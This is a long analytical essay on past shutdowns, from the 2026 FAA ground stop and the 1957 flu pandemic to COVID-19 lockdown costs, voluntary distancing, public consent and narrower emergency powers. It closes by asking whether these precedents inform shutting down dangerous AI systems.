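It was the longest nationwide ground stop since 2001. By 9 p.m. airlines had cancelled about 7,000 flights and delayed more than 8,000, according to NPR's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The FAA later counted about 12,462 cancellations but said the ground stop had not directly caused all of them.

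ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the preliminary root cause was the "bad installation" of a new router. A fault in a fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself, and the router flooded the network with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked the two sites where the flood began.

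Some people first suspected AI, within hours of the failure and well before anyone knew the cause. The FAA had expanded an AI tool for planning air routes only days before, and *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the homeland security secretary was looking into a connection. The tool's maker denied any connection the same day, and the investigation has since pointed to the router.

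This case shows that a shutdown does not need a vivid threat. Few passengers could have pictured the danger, which was that controllers might lose track of planes or be unable to talk to their pilots. As in 2001, managers used a routine tool, and they could expect to release the planes within hours.

### Influenza in 1957 and 1968

New strains of influenza caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that each killed about a million people worldwide, and that the first killed about 116,000 Americans and the second about 100,000. Some schools closed because so many pupils or teachers were ill, but no major country ordered a general closure of schools, shops and workplaces.

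In 1957 this was a deliberate choice. That August, before the main American wave, the country's state health officers advised that closing schools or restricting public gatherings would have no practical benefit, because they expected the virus to spread anyway.

COVID-19 was more dangerous, which explains part of the difference. Adjusted to the 2020 population, the 1957 flu's American death toll would be about 220,000. COVID-19 killed about 350,000 Americans in 2020 alone, even with closures and voluntary distancing. But severity can't fully explain the difference, because the health officers in 1957 rejected closures before they knew how many people the flu would kill.

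People in 1957 were also more used to epidemics than people in 2020. Parents had lived through summers of polio, almost every child caught measles, and many older people remembered the far deadlier influenza of 1918. Another bad epidemic frightened people but did not seem like a breakdown of normal life. Newspapers covered the outbreak, but nobody could follow a running death count or watch videos from crowded hospitals abroad on a phone.

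In 1957, doctors could also use antibiotics to treat the bacterial pneumonia that often follows influenza, and manufacturers delivered a vaccine within months. Too few people received it in time to change the epidemic much, but it gave officials something to promote besides closures. In early 2020 there was no vaccine against COVID-19, and officials could present a lockdown as a way to delay infections until one arrived. Closing offices was also less disruptive in 2020, because many people could work over the internet.

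None of these differences made a closure inevitable or impossible. Many American cities closed schools, churches and theatres in 1918, without television or remote work. Sweden had good internet connections and the same news as other countries in 2020, but kept most schools and shops open.

The 1957 pandemic therefore comes close to the test case that the argument from past shutdowns needs, a danger that was vivid and disruptive to stop but brought no shutdown. But influenza was so familiar that a defender of the argument can say the deaths of 1957 never became vivid in the way that those of 2020 did. Ruling that out would require measuring how vivid each threat seemed at the time, without looking at how people responded. Otherwise it is too easy to call a threat vivid only when it led to a shutdown.

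### Starting a shutdown and keeping it going

Existing rules and routines that favoured stopping seem to have mattered at least as much as fear. European controllers had guidance on volcanic ash, and American air traffic managers had the ground stop. Japan's reactors had to stop for inspection anyway. Roosevelt had no such routine, but most of the banking system had already closed when he acted. In the 1957 flu pandemic, professional advice favoured staying open, and it did not change even though about 116,000 Americans died.

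The size of the loss alone is a poor guide to how long people will put up with a shutdown. The ash closure lasted less than a week in Britain. Its heavy losses fell on a small number of airlines, which had no substitute for flying and had a trade body to complain on their behalf. Japan's reactor shutdown was far more expensive but lasted for years, because imported fuel replaced the lost electricity and millions of customers shared the bill. Japanese power companies lost money too and wanted to restart their reactors, so the need for local consent probably also helped keep them shut.

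A shutdown can end while the original danger remains. Depositors could have started another run when US banks began reopening on 13 March 1933, and there was still ash over Europe as flights resumed on 20 April 2010. People went back because somebody had given them a reason to think the remaining risk was acceptable. Depositors had a government guarantee, and airlines had a limit on the ash concentration that aircraft could fly through.

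These explanations are plausible, but the cases can't prove them. The 2026 ground stop refutes the claim that only a vivid threat can bring a shutdown, and Japan refutes the claim that a rich society will never give up something expensive for years. But no single case shows how likely a shutdown is when the next threat appears. The cases are not independent either, since the two American ground stops came from the same organisation with the same habits. And records are much better for shutdowns that happened than for those that were proposed but quietly rejected, so adding more famous examples would not remove this selection bias.

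There are also too many possible causes for so few cases. They include whether the threat was vivid, whether a rule favoured stopping, whether a substitute existed, whether the losses were widely shared, and whether the halt was easy to reverse. Even with only yes or no answers, these five can combine in 32 ways. The six cases here, together with the shutdowns of 2001 and 2020, can cover at most eight of them.

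## What lockdowns cost, and how much people stayed home unasked

World output fell by 2.7 percent in 2020, after growing by 3.0 percent in 2019, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). If it had grown by 3.0 percent again, output in 2020 would have been nearly 6 percent higher, a difference of about $5 trillion. Output fell by 10.9 percent in Spain, 10.0 percent in Britain and 2.1 percent in the United States, but grew by 2.3 percent in China.

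Government support had reached nearly $14 trillion by January 2021, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Update* (2021). About $7.8 trillion was extra spending or taxes that governments chose not to collect, and $6 trillion was loans, guarantees and investments in companies. Adding this money to the lost output would count much of the loss twice. For example, a payment to a laid-off waiter replaces income the waiter has already lost, and taxpayers cover that payment later.

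The economic recovery was fast. In the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*, Kose, Lee and Sugawara (2026) call it the strongest after any global recession since 1960. Five years on, world output per person was 10 percent above its 2019 level. Most of the shops, factories and workers were still there when the halt ended, as the grounded planes had been in 2001.

Lost schooling is harder to make up. Researchers measure the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' test scores vary. *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (Di Pietro, 2023) pooled many studies and found an average loss of about 0.19 standard deviations. Two similar reviews, cited in *The heterogeneity of Covid-19 learning loss across Italian primary and middle schools*, found 0.14 and 0.17. The World Bank assumes a pupil normally gains 0.40 in a year, so these losses amount to between a third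 and a half of a school year. Dutch primary pupils lost less, about 0.08, according to *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, but the loss was up to 60 percent larger among children of less-educated parents.

### Fear and orders arrived together

All of these figures measure the cost of the pandemic, and lockdowns account for only part of it. A restaurant that lost a customer in April 2020 lost the same money whether the law had closed its dining room or the customer was afraid to eat there. National accounts record the total loss without separating it by cause.

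Let *F* be the fall in activity in a place under orders, and *V* the fall that would have happened there anyway. The orders then caused *F* − *V*. Nobody can observe *V*, so researchers have to estimate it from the fall in a similar place without orders.

Simply comparing places with and without stay-at-home orders overstates the orders' effect, because rising deaths both frightened the public and led officials to act. In the simplest comparison of American counties in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020), the orders appeared to cut visits to businesses by about half. Accounting for local deaths reduced that estimate by a quarter. When the paper compared only neighbouring counties in the same week, the estimated drop was about 7 percent.

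### Shops on two sides of a county line

Goolsbee and Syverson used location records from almost 45 million phones, about a tenth of the US total, to count visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020. They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people routinely travel to work, but in different jurisdictions.

In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, were not. People on both sides heard the same local news and had similar reasons to worry. If visits fell further in Illinois than in Iowa in the same week, the order is the most likely reason. Other borders separated places that issued orders at different times, such as northern Illinois, on 20 March, and Wisconsin, the following week. Comparisons across both kinds of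 border gave almost the same result.

By mid-April, visits had fallen by 60 percent nationwide. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute only about 7 percentage points of that to the orders.

Suppose two similar shops each had 100 customers a day at the start of March. By mid-April, the shop under the order has 40, and the one across the border, with no order, has 47. The first shop's total fall, *F*, is 60 customers a day, and the fall without an order, *V*, is 53. The order therefore accounts for 7 of the 60 lost customers, about 12 percent, and the other 53 stayed away for other reasons.

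The orders may have had an even smaller effect. The underlying estimate is a proportion, so it can also mean that an order drove away about 7 percent of the customers who would still have come without it. In that case, the second shop would have had 43 customers, and the order would explain only 3 of the 60 that the first shop lost.

Other patterns suggest that fear explains most of the rest. Visits were falling steeply before most orders took effect, and they fell further where more people had died. People also avoided crowds. At the lowest point, the busiest fifth of businesses had lost over 70 percent of their visits and the quietest fifth about 45 percent. The same pattern appeared among barbers and car mechanics, so a switch to online shopping can't explain it. When local governments lifted their orders, visits rose by 6.8 percent, nearly reversing the 7.4 percent drop when the orders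 began. An update from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago added two later periods and again found that orders had only a modest effect.

The phone data record visits but not spending, so a customer who came half as often but spent twice as much each time would look like lost trade. The data also leave out factories. The comparison cancels out anything that affected both sides of a border equally, including federal measures and any alarm that an order in Illinois caused in Iowa.

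Orders also redirected customers more than their small effect on total trade suggests. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30 percent, while visits to food and drink shops rose by 27 percent. If restaurants spread the virus more than grocery shops do, those restrictions could have slowed infections without reducing total trade much.

### Denmark and Sweden

A comparison of Denmark and Sweden leads to a similar conclusion. Denmark relied heavily on laws and executive orders, while Sweden's Public Health Agency set most of the policy there and mainly issued recommendations, according to *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle*. Sweden kept shops, restaurants and most schools open.

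Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) used transactions at a large Scandinavian bank to estimate that consumer spending fell by about 25 percent in Sweden, and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark because of its shutdown. The margin of error on those 4 points is about one point either way. If Danes would have cut their spending as much as Swedes did without the shutdown orders, the orders account for about 14 percent of Denmark's 29 percent fall.

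It is less certain that Sweden shows what would have happened in Denmark without orders. The Swedish authorities advised people to keep their distance, so some of the 25 percent fall in spending came from people who stayed home because of that advice. Sweden also had noticeably more deaths per person, which may have frightened Swedes into spending less. But Denmark might also have had more deaths, and more fear, if it had stayed open, so this does not necessarily make the comparison invalid. Over 2020 as a whole, output fell 1.8 percent in Denmark and 1.9 percent in Sweden.

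The Danish orders also changed who stayed home. They cut spending among the young, especially in bars and restaurants, and one of the researchers thought this had probably curbed the spread of the virus. According to the University of Copenhagen's *In Scandinavia, corona restrictions only led to minor drop in consumer spending*, older and more vulnerable Danes then had less need to isolate themselves than their Swedish counterparts.

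### Why some estimates blame orders for most of the loss

Rácz (2025), in *Economic Costs of Distancing Policy Interventions*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Using data from 44 mostly rich economies, Rácz estimates that government measures caused about two-thirds of the fall in industrial production. Two months after the first measures, production was about 16 percent below its pre-pandemic level, and the measures accounted for around 10 points of that.

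Rácz separates the effects of fear and of government orders by how quickly people changed their behaviour. Rácz argues that people react to bad news at different times, so voluntary distancing should build up gradually across a country, while an order affects everyone at once. Rácz therefore treats the sudden drop in people's movements during the first two weeks of restrictions, about 18 percentage points, as the effect of policy, and most of the slower change as voluntary. A second calculation gives an estimate of how much each reduced economic output.

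This method works only if fear did not also rise suddenly. Most of these countries introduced their first restrictions in March 2020, when alarming news was arriving daily, and the method would count any sudden fear in those two weeks as an effect of policy. Some of the results also look too large. Rácz's model predicts that distancing would reduce retail trade by about 17 percent, when the actual fall was under 12 percent, and construction by 27 percent, when the actual fall was 20 percent. Both estimates exceed the whole loss, which is a reason for caution about how the method divides it.

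| What fell | Total fall | Part due to orders | Share due to orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to US businesses, spring 2020 | 60% | 7 points | About 12% |
| Consumer spending in Denmark, spring 2020 | 29% | 4 points | About 14% |
| Industrial production across countries, two months after first measures | 16% | About 10 points | About two-thirds |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Workers usually can't choose to close a factory the way customers can choose not to visit a shop. Goolsbee and Syverson measured the added effect of a stay-at-home order after much of life had already changed, while Rácz measured the effect of a country's whole first package of restrictions, including school closures and limits on gatherings. Rácz also deliberately includes people who stayed home because an order convinced them the danger was serious. The American comparison misses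 that effect if the news from Illinois also frightened people in Iowa.

There is fairly strong evidence that most of the fall in business at shops and restaurants was voluntary in the places studied. Two different study designs gave similar results, and Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits began falling before the orders. Applying their 12 percent to the whole $5 trillion would be a mistake, because orders may have mattered much more for factories and building sites, and in countries with stricter lockdowns.

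### How many lives the orders saved

In June 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that lockdowns and related measures had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries, as reported in Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. They used recorded deaths to infer how many people had caught the virus and how fast it had spread. They then calculated how many people would have died by 4 May if it had kept spreading as it did at first. The NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) puts the number of lives saved in Britain at 470,000. It reports that no more than about 4 percent of the population of the 11 countries had caught the virus by 4 May, so the epidemic could have grown much larger.

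The main objection is that the model, by design, attributed most of the effect to lockdowns. The reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, could change only on the date a measure began, so the model could not capture people keeping their distance a week earlier. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* points out that the model also favoured a few large changes over several small ones. That paper reconstructed British infections without the same restriction and found that they were probably falling before the full lockdown began.

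In *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024) pooled studies that compared places with different policies and concluded that the lockdowns of spring 2020 had a relatively small effect on deaths. In *Did lockdowns work?*, they used studies that rank countries by strictness to estimate that lockdowns reduced mortality by 3.2 percent compared with milder policies like Sweden's.

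Critics object mostly to how Herby and colleagues chose their studies. The researchers left out epidemic models, studies of a single country or state, and studies that looked only at the timing of lockdowns. They argue that such studies are biased, and that including well-timed lockdowns would exaggerate the effect of an average one. But if early action matters, averaging early and late lockdowns will hide its benefit. They decided to exclude the timing studies in September 2021, but mistakenly left that rule out of their published protocol. Cochrane Austria, which assesses medical evidence, noted in its review of an earlier version that the selection rules focused more on excluding studies than on including them. Herby and colleagues also define lockdowns very broadly, counting any single compulsory measure, such as closing schools or requiring masks.

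The two estimates conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. Flaxman and colleagues assumed a baseline in which nobody changed their behaviour, which was never likely with thousands of people dying. Herby and colleagues estimated what strict rules added to milder ones. The first figure overstates what orders achieved because it includes lives people saved through their own caution. We can learn little from the second about a country that did nothing at all.

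A small effect on shopping also doesn't imply a small effect on deaths. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, that voluntary caution cuts this to 1.1, and that an order cuts it to 0.9. The order accounts for less than a tenth of the total reduction. But after ten rounds of infection, 100 new cases per round would have grown to about 260 without the order and shrunk to about 35 with it. Real epidemics are messier, partly because people relax as cases fall, but this is why the economic studies can't settle the dispute over how many lives the orders saved.

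### Self-protection and collective sacrifice

If most of the customers who stayed home in 2020 were protecting themselves, much of the lost business is weak evidence that societies will make a sacrifice to stop a danger. A person who skips a restaurant for fear of infection benefits personally, and doesn't need to trust the government or agree with anyone else to do so.

Syverson drew a similar distinction in an article from the University of Chicago's business school. People take precautions until the nuisance outweighs the reduction in their own risk, but they don't fully count the risk they pose to others. Syverson therefore saw a sound case for orders that require more caution than people would choose themselves. This extra restraint is the part that resembles a collective sacrifice. In the American and Danish data, it accounts for 4 to 7 percentage points of lost visits or spending,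 which is still a large loss but much smaller than the headline figures.

Some people who stayed home voluntarily may also have done so to protect others, such as a grandparent. Phone and bank records can't distinguish them from people who feared for themselves or were following official advice. The preference for quiet shops is consistent with all three motives.

The small effect of orders also does not show that people would have resisted larger demands. Most customers were already staying away, so the orders required relatively little more of them, at least until compliance began to slip. If people had not been afraid, the same orders might have kept far more customers at home or provoked far more defiance. The spring of 2020 provides little evidence either way, because in most places people became afraid and governments issued orders within weeks of each other.

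School closures are better evidence of collective sacrifice. Children were at little risk of dying from COVID-19, and they gave up months of learning largely to protect older people. But the children had no say, and governments made the decision instead of their parents.

The distinction between voluntary caution and government orders matters for AI because voluntary caution may protect people much less from a dangerous AI system than from a virus. Someone who stays home is less likely to catch a virus even if the neighbours go out, but a firm that stops using a dangerous AI system gains little safety if its rivals keep running it. Fear alone might therefore not lead firms to shut down their systems, even though it kept people out of shops.

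### Who paid

Public money made the 2020 shutdowns easier to bear. Suppose a worker who earns $3,000 a month can't work for three months. Without help, the household loses $9,000. If the government pays 80 percent of the wages, the household loses $1,800 and the other $7,200 becomes public debt, which taxpayers repay over many years. Society still loses three months of the worker's output, so *C* in the earlier inequality is unchanged, but the household initially bears only a fifth of the lost wages.

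Governments responded quickly, committing $11.7 trillion, close to 12 percent of world output, by 11 September 2020, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Policies to Address the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). About half was spending and tax relief. The other half included loans and guarantees, which helped firms survive but often left them with debts to repay. The IMF credited the response with supporting vulnerable people and firms and reducing the economic damage.

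Income support also makes it harder to separate voluntary from ordered distancing. Rácz notes that it may have encouraged people with symptoms to stay home. Without it, some of them would have been just as frightened but could not have afforded to miss work. Some of what the studies count as voluntary caution may therefore have depended on a collective decision to pay for it.

In January 2021, rich countries had planned several years of support for households, while much of the support in poorer countries was already expiring, according to IMF figures reported by Tax Notes (2021). Where support ran out, families had to bear more of the loss themselves, whether they stayed home out of fear or because the law required it.

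## Public consent to lockdowns, then and since

On the evening of 23 March 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people in Britain to stay at home. The next day, the polling firm YouGov (2020) asked 2,788 adults whether they supported or opposed the new rules. The question listed the only permitted reasons for going out: to buy basic necessities, exercise once a day, get medical help, care for a vulnerable person, or travel to work that was absolutely necessary and could not be done from home. YouGov's *Two thirds of Britons say it’s going to be easy to follow* reports that 93 percent supported the rules, including 76 percent who did so strongly. Strong support ranged from 60 percent of people aged 18 to 24 to 85 percent of those aged 65 or over, who were in far more danger from the virus.

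These people were agreeing to a short lockdown. Johnson had promised to review the rules after three weeks, and 66 percent expected those weeks to be easy. King's College London's *Life under lockdown* (2020), a survey of 2,250 UK residents in early April, still found support for the measures, though many people were struggling with them. England did not begin to ease the rules until 13 May, seven weeks after they started.

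The 93 percent support is also less impressive if fear was already keeping most people at home, as it apparently was in the United States and Denmark. People more readily support an order to do what they are already doing, especially when the government has just promised to pay most of their wages.

### How lockdowns raised support for governments

Governments gained support by imposing lockdowns, at least for a few weeks. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, using a survey that happened to be running when the lockdowns began. The survey company recruited about 1,000 adults in each of 15 western European countries between 2 March and 3 April 2020. It sent invitations in batches, so in the seven countries that began a national lockdown during those weeks, some people answered before the lockdown and others after it. The two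 groups were similar in age, education and political ideology, so a difference in their support for the government probably came from something that happened between the earlier and later answers.

After a lockdown began, the share of people intending to vote for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher than before. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy rose by about 3 percent of the full scale, which for trust, measured from 0 to 4, was about an eighth of a point.

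This was a rally effect in the broad sense, but Bol and colleagues doubt that the crisis itself caused it. If fear of the virus had driven people towards their leaders, support should have risen with deaths and over time, but they found no clear sign of either. Closing schools or workplaces had no measurable effect on support, nor did announcing a lockdown before it began. They conclude that people saw the lockdowns as necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them.

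The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. People also take a lockdown as a sign of how serious the danger is. Some may have rallied because the order alarmed them, and the survey could not distinguish them from people who admired the decision. The official death count is also a crude measure of fear, since people in one country could be frightened by conditions in another country's hospitals.

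The survey ended three weeks after Italy's lockdown, the earliest of the seven, so it cannot show how long the rise in support lasted. It also measured support for governments, and a voter can approve of a government's decision but not keep following its rules for months.

### How long people kept to the rules

People got worse at keeping their distance over 2020 but better at wearing masks. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone location data from 124. It adjusted for changes in how strict the rules were during the year, so a fall in adherence means that people were doing less than they had earlier under equally strict rules.

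The surveys used a five-point scale. Five to six months after a country's first compulsory measure, people scored 0.68 points lower on avoiding gatherings than in the first month, and 0.54 points lower on avoiding going out. Two months later the scores had recovered slightly, to 0.54 and 0.46 points below the first month. Mask wearing rose throughout, and by then it was almost a full point higher than in the first month. The phone data showed a steeper decline in distancing, with adherence, as measured by visits to shops and leisure venues, down 46 percent at its lowest.

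Wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes a habit, while each further month without seeing friends is probably harder than the last. Being unable to afford to stay home seems to explain less of the decline in adherence, which was fastest in richer countries. Falling death rates did not fully account for the decline either. Petherick and colleagues could not establish the causes from this kind of data, and they treat "pandemic fatigue" as only one possible explanation.

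Adherence to lockdowns held up better in countries where people trusted one another, but trust in institutions made unexpectedly little difference. One plausible reason is that staying home feels pointless if you think your neighbours are ignoring the rules.

Support for lockdowns could recover after it fell. About 73 percent of the 2,740 British adults whom YouGov (2020) surveyed on 1 November supported the second lockdown Johnson had announced for England, which was to last four weeks with schools open. Support went back up to 85 percent in January 2021, when a third lockdown began during a much worse wave of infections, according to YouGov's *Vast majority support the new measures*. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study that followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022, also found that support for most measures varied with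 the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules.

Behaviour in England also moved back towards normal. *Pandemic risk-related behaviour change in England from June 2020 to March 2022* (Steyn, Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 2.2 million questionnaires. Precautions peaked in January 2021, ten months after the first lockdown, when about 89 percent of people reported no close contact outside their household the day before. By March 2022 only 41 percent did, although infections were at the highest level the study recorded. Steyn and colleagues interpret this partly as fatigue. But most adults had been vaccinated by then and the government had lifted its restrictions, so many people may have judged that they were no longer in much danger.

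People may accept a strict lockdown more readily than a long one. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which lengthening a proposed lockdown reduced acceptance far more than extending it to more activities. In a Spanish survey, people were also less willing to be confined when the proposed period was longer.

### Party and protest

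In the United States, support depended heavily on party. A poll of 2,247 adults at the start of December 2020, reported by Fortune (2020), found that 87 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans would support a national stay-at-home order. The virus was no less dangerous to Republicans, so the danger alone can't explain the 63-point gap between the parties.

Part of the explanation may be who proposed the lockdown. In an earlier poll, Fortune asked some people whether they would support another lockdown if President Donald Trump proposed it, and others whether they would if Joe Biden did. Of the Republicans asked about Trump, 54 percent said yes. The drop from 54 to 24 percent does not measure the effect of Trump's name, because three months and an election separated the two polls. But it seems unlikely that most Republicans objected to lockdowns on principle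 if over half would have accepted one from their own president.

Elsewhere, opponents of lockdowns were often a minority in polls but still held large protests. Tens of thousands of people marched in Berlin in August 2020, and the Netherlands had several nights of riots in January 2021 after the government imposed a curfew. China kept its lockdowns longest. In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, and many people blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims. Protests spread to several cities, and the government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December. The protests may not have been decisive, since the economy was weak and a more infectious variant was already spreading despite the controls.

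### The verdict in retrospect

Most people in Britain still think the lockdowns were right, while opinion in the United States and Canada is more divided. The British figures below come from YouGov (2024) and its later *While the public say the Conservatives handled the pandemic badly*. The Canadian figure comes from the polling firm Research Co. (2026). The American figures come from a 2024 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, and from Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026).

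| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2024 | 4,891 British adults | Should the government have done the lockdowns? | 65% yes, 23% no |
| YouGov, March 2025 | British adults | Was it right to impose national lockdowns? | 71% right |
| Harvard, spring 2024 | 1,017 US adults | Was closing indoor dining a good idea? | 63% yes |
| Napolitan, January 2026 | 1,000 US registered voters | Would you vote for a candidate who would bring back lockdowns and mask mandates if new cases emerged, or one who would avoid them? | 48% bring back, 42% avoid |
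| Research Co., March 2026 | Canadian adults | Were we right to have strict public health measures? | 53% yes |

British voters are unhappy with how their government handled the pandemic, and more of them think it did too little than too much. In March 2025, 35 percent said it had not been strict enough and 22 percent said it had been too strict. When YouGov (2025) asked 7,507 adults in November 2025 about the government's initial response, 63 percent called it too slow and 6 percent too quick.

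The Napolitan result is close, and its question combines lockdowns with masks, which are much easier to live with. Even so, 48 percent is surprisingly high, because 67 percent of the same voters said catching COVID was now much like catching flu or a bad cold, and few of them can have wanted to shut the country down for that. Many probably used the question to say which side they had been on in 2020. Canadian answers also split by party, with 72 percent of Liberal voters but only 37 percent of Conservatives calling the strict measures right.

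Another weakness of retrospective approval is that people who missed a parent's funeral to obey the rules have a strong reason to believe the rules were worth it. Nobody can tell them how many deaths a milder policy would have caused, and the poll results would be different if they knew.

### The case that consent was badly informed

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that democratic institutions failed during the pandemic. They point out that before 2020, official reviews had found little good evidence that closures would stop a respiratory pandemic and had warned of serious social harm. Governments then adopted closures within weeks, without a serious public assessment of the harm they would do. Leading scientists and officials treated critics as dangerous when they should have answered them. In October 2020, for example,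 three academics published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the old and letting everyone else live normally, and the head of the US National Institutes of Health privately called for a swift and devastating public rebuttal. Macedo and Lee also find that American states with longer closures did not have clearly lower COVID death rates before vaccines arrived.

If they are right, the public's approval of lockdowns in March 2020 means less than it seems to. People agreed to a policy whose harms their leaders had not worked out, and relied on experts who sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. Many of those harms fell on people who had little influence over the decision, such as children and workers who could not do their jobs from home.

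Public health researchers dispute the claim that closures achieved little. The European model by Flaxman and colleagues found a substantial effect, although some of what it attributed to lockdowns was due to voluntary caution. Comparing American states understates the effect of closures, because New York had a huge outbreak before it closed anything and people in states with loose rules also stayed home out of fear. Similar death rates therefore do not show that staying home was useless.

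According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the second report of Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives". It also rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the first one on 23 March 2020, because they had clear advice to do so. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) adds that the lockdowns became inevitable only because of the governments' own earlier acts and omissions, which partly concedes the critics' point. A government that has prepared badly may leave the public to choose between a lockdown and disaster, and accepting the lockdown does not mean endorsing the preparation.

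The argument about class fits the polls less well. In the December 2020 American poll, 70 percent of people earning between $15,000 and $30,000 supported a national stay-at-home order, compared with 50 percent of those earning over $150,000. Poorer workers lost more from closures, but they were also more likely to catch the virus at work.

### Narrower emergency powers

American state legislatures began to limit public health powers during the pandemic. The most precise count, by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2023), found that 25 states passed 65 laws limiting emergency authority in the 2021 and 2022 legislative sessions, out of 539 such bills proposed. Another 17 laws, in 12 states, expanded it. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) at Temple University found that 21 states had limited the power of governors or state health officials to issue emergency orders by May 2022. Its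 count is probably lower because it leaves out limits on local officials.

Counts for later years are less exact. Stein (2026), in *Weakened public health powers could hamper states' outbreak responses*, reports that more than half of the states have changed their emergency health powers since the pandemic, many of them to weaken those powers, and that at least 15 new laws restrict the declaration of a health emergency. The details vary a great deal:

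- Ohio's legislators gave themselves the power to overturn health orders, according to KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat*.
- A 2025 law in Utah stops health departments from using "orders of constraint", which could ban gatherings or impose quarantine in a declared emergency. ASTHO, the association of state health officials, lists it among several recent limits.
- Florida, Texas and Oklahoma took away powers to require masks.

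Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, told Stein that such limits are "like telling the police department that you can't arrest people", but James Hodge, a professor of public health law, said he was fine with more accountability for the most restrictive measures. Many of these laws delay a lockdown without forbidding it, because a legislature can still approve one. But if infections double every three days, waiting two weeks for a vote means about 25 times as many infections when the order takes effect.

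Legislators cut these powers even though most Americans told pollsters that the main closures had been a good idea. State laws don't require a national majority. Republicans control many state legislatures, and most of the voters who were angriest about lockdowns were Republicans. The anger has lasted. *What were the Covid ‘lockdowns,’ really?* (Kaur 2026) describes a Senate hearing in July 2026 at which Republican lawmakers berated Anthony Fauci, the former White House medical adviser, saying he had caused unnecessary suffering.

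### Would people agree again?

In March 2025 the polling firm Savanta asked 2,205 people in Britain how they would respond to a full lockdown in a new pandemic. PoliticsHome's *Public Likely To Comply With Lockdown Measures To Halt New Pandemic* (2025) reports that 38 percent said they would be more likely to comply than in 2020, 36 percent equally likely and 22 percent less likely. Savanta's research director suspected that some of the 38 percent were tacitly admitting they had broken the rules last time.

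Answers like these are poor forecasts of behaviour, because people give up nothing by answering and have to imagine the danger that would decide how they acted. In a recent experiment, *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’*, people said they would be much more willing to stay home when ill in a serious pandemic than they were at the time. A poll taken in calm conditions may therefore underestimate willingness in an emergency. It may also overestimate it, because people picture the first three weeks of a shutdown more easily than the fourth month.

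People also tend to prefer restrictions that fall on others. When YouGov asked people in 25 countries what they would accept in another pandemic like COVID-19, a ban on foreign arrivals was the most popular of eleven measures. Surveys are more useful when they make people choose between losses. HERU's *latest blog on our study into public preferences for pandemic lockdowns* describes a University of Aberdeen study that did this by asking people how many extra deaths they would accept in return for a less strict lockdown.

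The pandemic could have made the next shutdown easier, by showing people that a society can stop and start again, or harder, by using up their patience. Easier looks more likely in Britain, where large majorities defend the lockdowns and three-quarters say they would comply at least as well again. The main damage is to trust in the people who would order a shutdown. In Ipsos' *COVID-19 five years on*, 51 percent of Britons said the pandemic had damaged their trust in the government to do the right thing, although 33 percent said their trust in scientists had risen.

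In the United States the second effect is stronger, and it has changed the law. Even if most Americans would accept another lockdown, officials in many states now have less authority to order one. But these limits mostly apply to public health and don't restrict air traffic managers or bank regulators. Someone who resents having had to close a restaurant in 2020 might also readily support shutting down something else.

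Duration is probably the greater difficulty. Most people in the Savanta poll would support a lockdown of four to 16 weeks, but support fell sharply for anything longer. Johnson asked for three weeks in March 2020, and the public has never been asked to approve a lockdown with no expected end.

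## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

Writers on AI safety began using the pandemic as evidence about AI within months of its start, and they have disagreed ever since about what it shows. Most of the debate took place on online forums such as LessWrong, where researchers and amateurs comment on one another's posts. Much of it concerns the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from fairly limited to powerful enough to transform the world. A fast takeoff would take hours, days or weeks. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Nobody could organise a shutdown during the fastest takeoffs, so past shutdowns are useful evidence only if events move more slowly.

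### Reasons to expect a strong reaction

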